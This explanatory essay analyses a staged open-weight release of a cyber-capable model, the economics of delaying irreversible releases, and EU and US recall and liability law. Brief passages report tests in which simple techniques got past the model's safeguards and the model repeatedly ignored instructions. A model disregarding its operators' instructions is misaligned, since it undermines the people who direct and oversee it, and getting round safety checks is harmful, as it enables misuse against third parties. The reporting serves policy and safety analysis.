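When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It then widened access before publishing the weights.

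Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Concordia AI works with Z.AI on risk management, so Wagner is not an independent judge of the release.

Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.AI added several layers of protection by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. When it announced the model, Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used it.

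In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, and a hosted model has protections that can't be enforced on a downloaded one. But the results show that the safeguards gave little protection once the weights were public.

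A month later, the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Ignored instructions could also affect honest operators, and Z.AI might have been able to reduce the problem with more training.

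Either Z.AI's partners found these problems during the two-week trial and Z.AI released the model without solving them, or the trial was too short or too narrow to find them. A saved copy of the model's page lists 410,074 downloads of *GLM-5.3* in a month, as well as 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones published by other people. The full model has 753 billion parameters, which makes it too large for most people to run, so many of those downloads may not be working copies.

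The delay may also have helped by giving defenders time to use the model first. Z.AI published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. Axios reports that Z.AI considered more than 1,000 of its findings critical or high in severity. But the delay was only two weeks, and organisations in the Verizon study took a median of 43 days to fix known exploited flaws.

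Anthropic gave defenders more time by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to trusted partners. Fasano and colleagues say these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as having similarly strong abilities, so even this longer head start was temporary.

### How much is waiting worth?

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar choice: whether to develop a natural area when people might later learn that it was more valuable undisturbed. If they wait, they can still develop it, but if they develop it now, they can't act on what they learn. Waiting therefore has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

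Henry (1974) reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. This is true even if the planner isn't cautious, because the benefit of a reversible option comes from being able to use new information.

In an invented example with two periods, an open model is worth 10 in each period. It has a 10% chance of having a flaw that would cause a loss of 150 in the second period. Hosting the model is worth only 6 a period, because some people need the weights. The table shows what each choice is worth if the developer doesn't publish or keep a model after learning that it is flawed.

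| Choice | Period one | Period two without a flaw | Period two with a flaw | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | 10 | 10 | −140 | 5 |
| Publish a revocable version at once | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| Host first, and the trial would reveal any flaw | 6 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Host first, and the trial would miss any flaw | 6 | 10 | −140 | 1 |

The irrevocable release is worth 10 in the first period. In the second, its expected benefit is another 10 and the expected harm from the flaw is 15, so its expected value over both periods is 5. The revocable release is worth 19 because the developer can withdraw it if the flaw appears, before the harm occurs.

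Most trials will fall between the last two rows. If d is the chance that hosting reveals the flaw when there is one, hosting first is worth 1 + 14d, which is more than 5 if d is above 4/14, or about 29%. The 4 is what users lose by waiting, and the 14 is the expected loss that a perfect trial would prevent.

Changing these figures can reverse the decision. If hosting were worth 9 a period instead of 6, the developer would lose only 1 by waiting, and a trial with more than a 7% chance of finding the flaw would be worthwhile. But if the chance of a flaw were 2% instead of 10%, even a perfect trial would prevent an expected loss of only 2.8, less than the 4 still lost by waiting, so the developer should publish at once.

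The developer could also keep hosting the model and never publish it. Permanent hosting would be worth 11.4 over the two periods if the developer could withdraw a flawed model before it did any harm. That is more than hosting first and then publishing would be worth, unless d were above about 74%. Over a longer time, publishing becomes more attractive because a sound open model brings an extra 4 every period. With six periods and a d of 50%, publishing after the first period is worth 46, compared with 33 for permanent hosting. This comparison assumes that the harm from the flaw totals 150, but if nobody corrects the published copies, the harm may keep growing too.

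The value of d depends partly on how many requests the trial receives. If a flaw appears once in a million requests, a trial needs about 340,000 realistic requests for a 29% chance of the flaw appearing at least once, and somebody still has to recognise it. A few security partners might not send that many requests, but a popular hosted service could receive that many within hours.

Z.AI gave one related model a much broader trial. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Ox Alpha, a popular model on OpenRouter, turned out to be GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights Z.AI then published. This shows that a developer can expose a model to a wide variety of users before releasing its weights, though the article doesn't present the trial as a safety measure.

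### Weights that a developer can revoke

The revocable release does best in the example, but no one yet has a practical way to revoke a large open-weight model. One approach is hardware locking, which restricts the model to approved, secure hardware. The developer could encrypt the weights and have the hardware decrypt them only with a valid key. If the keys expired regularly, the developer could end the model's use by refusing to renew them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes this kind of method as promising but notes that nobody has demonstrated it with a frontier model.

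Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, could let a developer disable a model after release. Users would run an encrypted model on their own machines, but only the developer could put their requests into the form the model needs, so the model would become useless if the developer stopped doing this. According to Casper and colleagues, current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.3.

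A developer could also publish most of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own server. The user's machine and the server would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down. Attackers might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how hard this would be for large models. If someone obtained a complete, unlocked copy of the weights, none of these methods would work on that copy.

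Casper and colleagues point out that methods letting the developer revoke a model don't produce an open-weight model in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. They suggest using these methods as a stage before full release.

Researchers and companies that value open weights for their permanence could not rely on a model that needs the developer's permission to run. A government might also order the developer to withhold that permission.

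The 19 in the table is therefore too high, because it is based on revocable weights being worth as much to users as permanent ones. If they are worth v in each period, the total is 1.9v. This is higher than the total for permanent hosting only if v is more than 6, so developers have little reason to build such a complicated system unless users clearly prefer it to an ordinary hosted model.

### The case against waiting

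Delaying a release has drawbacks even if the model turns out to be safe. Until the release, researchers can't study the weights, companies can't adapt them and defenders have to rely on hosted models. If Z.AI had still been holding back GLM-5.2 in July 2026, Hugging Face would probably have taken longer to investigate its break-in. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI argued for giving advanced defensive tools to small security teams, not just to customers chosen by a few companies.

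The AI Frontiers commentary argues that developers and governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and there is no less burdensome way to reduce it. Otherwise, it warns, most people will depend on a few companies for technology they can't inspect or control. It also argues that restrictions need solid evidence, and that the evidence of catastrophic risk was mostly speculative.

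The commentary claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim is now out of date in computer security. Fasano and colleagues describe models that can build complete, sophisticated attacks on software by themselves. The argument about dependence on a few companies is still strong, and may be stronger now that those companies decide who can use the best defensive tools.

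Supporters of openness and supporters of caution also agree on more than the debate suggests. The commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a written explanation of the decision. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do if the evaluations leave serious doubt.

Hosted trials can't remove that doubt entirely. They may miss rare failures, and a trial in August can't show which answers will become wrong the following year. People in a trial also use the model as its developer made it, so the trial provides little evidence about the derivatives they will build later. If d is low because the important flaws take years to appear, the drawbacks of a short trial may outweigh its benefits. A low d weakens the case for a brief delay, but it doesn't make immediate release safer. When the possible harm is severe, it may be a reason to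 keep hosting the model.

Another objection is that withholding a new model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from an existing one. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. OpenAI relied partly on this comparison with existing models when it released gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also uses it, and recommends the most demanding checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well behind.

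Whether a model needs the most demanding checks before release can depend on the test used. In Z.AI's results, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of every closed model in the comparison. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, far behind Claude Mythos 5 at 78.0%. GLM-5.3 therefore needed those checks based on its CyberGym result but not on its ExploitBench result.

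It also depends on which models are used for comparison. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in the same tests, so GLM-5.3 was a large advance on what anyone could already download. Claude Mythos 5 is more capable, but few attackers could access it, so Kimi K3 is the better baseline for misuse.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint US and UK government evaluation in which the open model Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on a target, the most severe outcome, in 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, tested without their safeguards, did so in 20 tasks on average. This early result suggested that open models were less dangerous than they seemed, but GLM-5.3 came out only weeks later and did much better than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.AI's tests.

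One developer's caution may also have little effect if others publish similar models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model it had tested was four to seven months behind the best closed ones in computer security. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, withholding the weights prevents at most about six months of misuse. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

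But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose developers accept any release that makes attackers at most 10% more effective than the best open model already available. Ten releases could each pass this test and together make attackers about 2.6 times as effective, and 20 could make them about 6.7 times as effective.

Concordia AI and Z.AI recognise this problem and recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend. Developers could do this by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in 2025, as well as with the latest ones. Defences also improve, so attackers who are 2.6 times as effective will not necessarily do 2.6 times as much harm. But a developer that relies on better defences needs evidence that people have installed them, because it can't withdraw the weights if they haven't.

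## Can a government order an AI model to be recalled?

In the European Union, the law allows it. The AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to withdraw or recall it. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the developer can't take back weights that other people have copied.

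### Article 93 of the AI Act

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*, official text as of 27 July 2026). A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that this includes companies based outside the EU.

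A provider has good reason to treat such a request as an order, because the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a small developer.

The Commission must evaluate a model and find serious grounds for concern before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most advanced models). Article 93 does not require this for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model commits to reducing the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case.

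The enforcement reported so far consists of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 providers. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls but reserved them for extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

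The Commission may also be able to act only when it is too late. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the act's scope. If they are right, the Commission cannot request a recall until about the time when open weights can no longer be recalled.

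A staged release would give the Commission more time. If a developer first offers a hosted version in the EU, the model is already on the market, and the Commission could ask the developer to keep the weights private. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, so the Commission would have had to decide very quickly in that case.

### What the open-source exemptions cover

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Under a separate exemption, those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. These exemptions cover paperwork and don't remove a model from Article 93.

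The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit the exemptions to models that anyone can use, modify and redistribute for free. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama's licence requires extra permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta probably can't claim the exemptions for Llama.

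The licence must also guarantee that the developer won't invoke its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model, except through narrow safety terms. A developer that kept a general right to end all use of its model might therefore lose the exemptions.

Models with systemic risk don't get the exemptions. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model has to assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as the model is on the market or in use, even if the weights are public and the provider can't see or change most copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the act's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this difficulty and encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release.

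The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market, such as Llama 3.1 8B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission doesn't require them to retrain these models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. GPT-2, which scientists still use, took far fewer calculations to train than the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a guide to what counts as a general-purpose model.

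### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The computing power needed to train a given model rises roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, so someone modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. The attempts in *Deep Ignorance* to restore dangerous knowledge used less than a ten-thousandth of that many tokens.

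People who remove a model's safeguards will therefore almost never reach the threshold. The European Commission could still argue that they had greatly increased the systemic risk, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding. But according to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

When the original developer trains a model further, the Commission counts the result as the same model if both versions are built on one large pretraining run. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they may count as one. If the Commission requested a recall of GLM-5.3, it would have to specify whether the recall also covered the older, less capable weights of GLM-5.2.

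### What could a recall of published weights mean?

The AI Act defines recall for AI systems, which are working products such as chatbots, but not for models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of a system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. It defines withdrawal as an attempt to stop further supply. Even after the July 2026 amendments, both definitions cover only systems, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

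If courts apply the same idea to models, a recall requires an honest attempt rather than success. The developer of an open-weight model could delete the official files, ask repositories and cloud companies to remove copies, warn known users and publish a repaired version. It would be hard to justify a fine for failing to erase copies on machines the developer can't identify.

The developer would also need other people to cooperate. The Commission's guidelines treat the company that uploads a model as its provider, not the repository that stores it. Someone who re-uploads unchanged files, as happened with Mage-Flow, is apparently not a provider either, because they did not develop the model. The Commission might be able to act against repositories under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, hosts can become liable if they ignore notices about illegal content,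 but whether a recalled model's files count as illegal content is untested.

### Liability for defective software

The EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay compensation for certain harms caused by defects, even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. Models published before then stay under rules from 1985 that don't clearly cover software, however long people use them.

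A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software or the lack of an update needed for safety, and this was within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates.

A company that hosts a model clearly has this ability. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, so it arguably has control in the legal sense even over copies it can't change. However, the directive's preamble excludes liability where the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied. A developer therefore has a reason to publish repairs but little reason to make sure people install them.

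The directive might not cover weights. It excludes mere information, and weights might count as that because they do nothing without a program to run them. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's free model would probably be excluded, but this is less clear for a company that gives away weights and sells a hosted version of the same model. A manufacturer that builds a free model into a commercial product is liable for that product whether or not the model itself is excluded.

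The directive would still provide no compensation for many of the errors discussed in earlier sections. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or financial loss alone. Loan applicants whom a model rated too low would have to rely on other laws.

### The duty to supply security updates

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must fix security weaknesses throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and provide free security updates. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting.

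Developers now often stop attending to a model within one or two years, so five years of support would be a large change. But the act defines software as computer code, and lawyers could argue about whether weights are code or data. A phone app that contains a model is easier to classify than a file of weights alone. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a security weakness that the manufacturer must fix, since no developer knows how to prevent all jailbreaks.

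Even if the act covers weights, a manufacturer doesn't have to fix ordinary mistakes, such as misreading tax tables. Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, and organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. Where possible, manufacturers must set security updates to install automatically by default, which would raise uptake among careless operators. But users can switch this off, and the act doesn't require operators to install anything.

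### California's shutdown clause

California's legislature went further in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version defined the term to include all copies and derivatives, which critics read as covering copies on other people's computers.

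Supporters of open models objected that nobody could promise to shut down a model once its weights were published, and that the clause would therefore end open releases of the largest models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, accepted an amendment. The final version limited the shutdown requirement to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

The amendment resolved the objection, but it left the clause with almost no effect on open-weight models, because a developer that had published the weights would have had to switch off only its own copies. The bill still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives of their models from causing catastrophic harm, so developers of open models had other reasons to oppose it.

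Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risk of their use.

### Later rules in the United States and China

California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, which has no shutdown requirement. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, whether or not they release weights.

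The US government also runs a voluntary safety review of new models. Few details are public, but the review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). The government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, but Anthropic hosted both.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly concerned with matters such as content control and users' rights, with less attention to the particular problems of advanced AI. Still, a company that offers a public AI service must stop any illegal output it finds and correct the cause, for example through further training. This is close to the retraining in Christiano's argument, except that the authorities decide what counts as an error. The duty falls on whoever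 offers the service, and a developer that only publishes weights may not be offering one.

### Who has a duty to correct a copy?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether people can repay a loan, will require operators to monitor these systems and suspend the use of any that appear to pose a risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that recent amendments postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

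| Law | Developer | Host or repository | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Must respond to a recall request | No duty merely for storing another company's model | No duty, unless a very large modification makes it a provider |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Must correct a system that it supplies | No duty merely for storing a model | Must monitor the system and suspend it if it poses a risk |
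| Product Liability Directive | May have to pay for harm, if weights count as a product | Liable only in limited cases | Liable if it sells a product containing the model |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Must supply security updates, if weights are covered | Limited duties if it distributes a product commercially | No duty to install them |
| China's Interim Measures | Must correct its own public service | Must correct a service it offers | Must correct a service it offers to the public |

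Many copies fall outside all of these duties. The AI Act's definition of a deployer, its term for an operator, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so they don't have to install a repair. An insurer that sorts its post with an old open-weight model is using it professionally, but sorting post is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the insurer probably doesn't have to install one either.

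The law applies to other copies, but authorities cannot reach them in practice. From 2 December 2026 the AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and criminal law also punishes much of this conduct. However, an investigator has to find the person first, and someone who uses a derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a private computer may never come to a regulator's attention.

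### Should irreversible releases have special rules?

A regulator can have a hosted model switched off, but it cannot do the same for every copy of an open model. Applying the same rules to both therefore gives the public less protection from open models. This is the main argument for stricter checks before an open release.

At present, those checks depend mostly on the developer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks of it, but presented no comparable tests. They propose conditions that become stricter as models become more capable, with some weights perhaps available only to verified users. They don't want one rule for every open model, because even the ten most-downloaded text models differed in size by a factor of about 400.

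MacCarthy wants the same compulsory reviews for open and closed models, and a ban on any model that fails. Critics usually object that a ban would stop honest companies while criminals downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy replies that people still need a repository to get the files or a cloud company to run them, and that the law can regulate both. He compares the ban to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns.

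The takedowns described earlier only partly support MacCarthy's view, since determined users can still find copies and can run smaller models without a cloud company. A ban in one country would also do little about copies elsewhere, which is why he calls for cooperation with China.

No developer can fulfil a duty to recall published weights, and the original shutdown clause in SB 1047 had the same weakness. A careful company might therefore stop publishing models, while a less careful one ignored the law. Researchers and small companies would then lose models that they can inspect and repair themselves.

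There is therefore a much stronger case for requiring tests and waiting periods before the most capable models are released than for ordering recalls afterwards. For less dangerous models, the main problem is getting operators to install repairs, which stricter release rules would do little to solve. Governments could instead require operators to act on known flaws where errors harm other people, as the EU's high-risk rules are due to do. That would help the lender's applicants even if the model's developer no longer existed.
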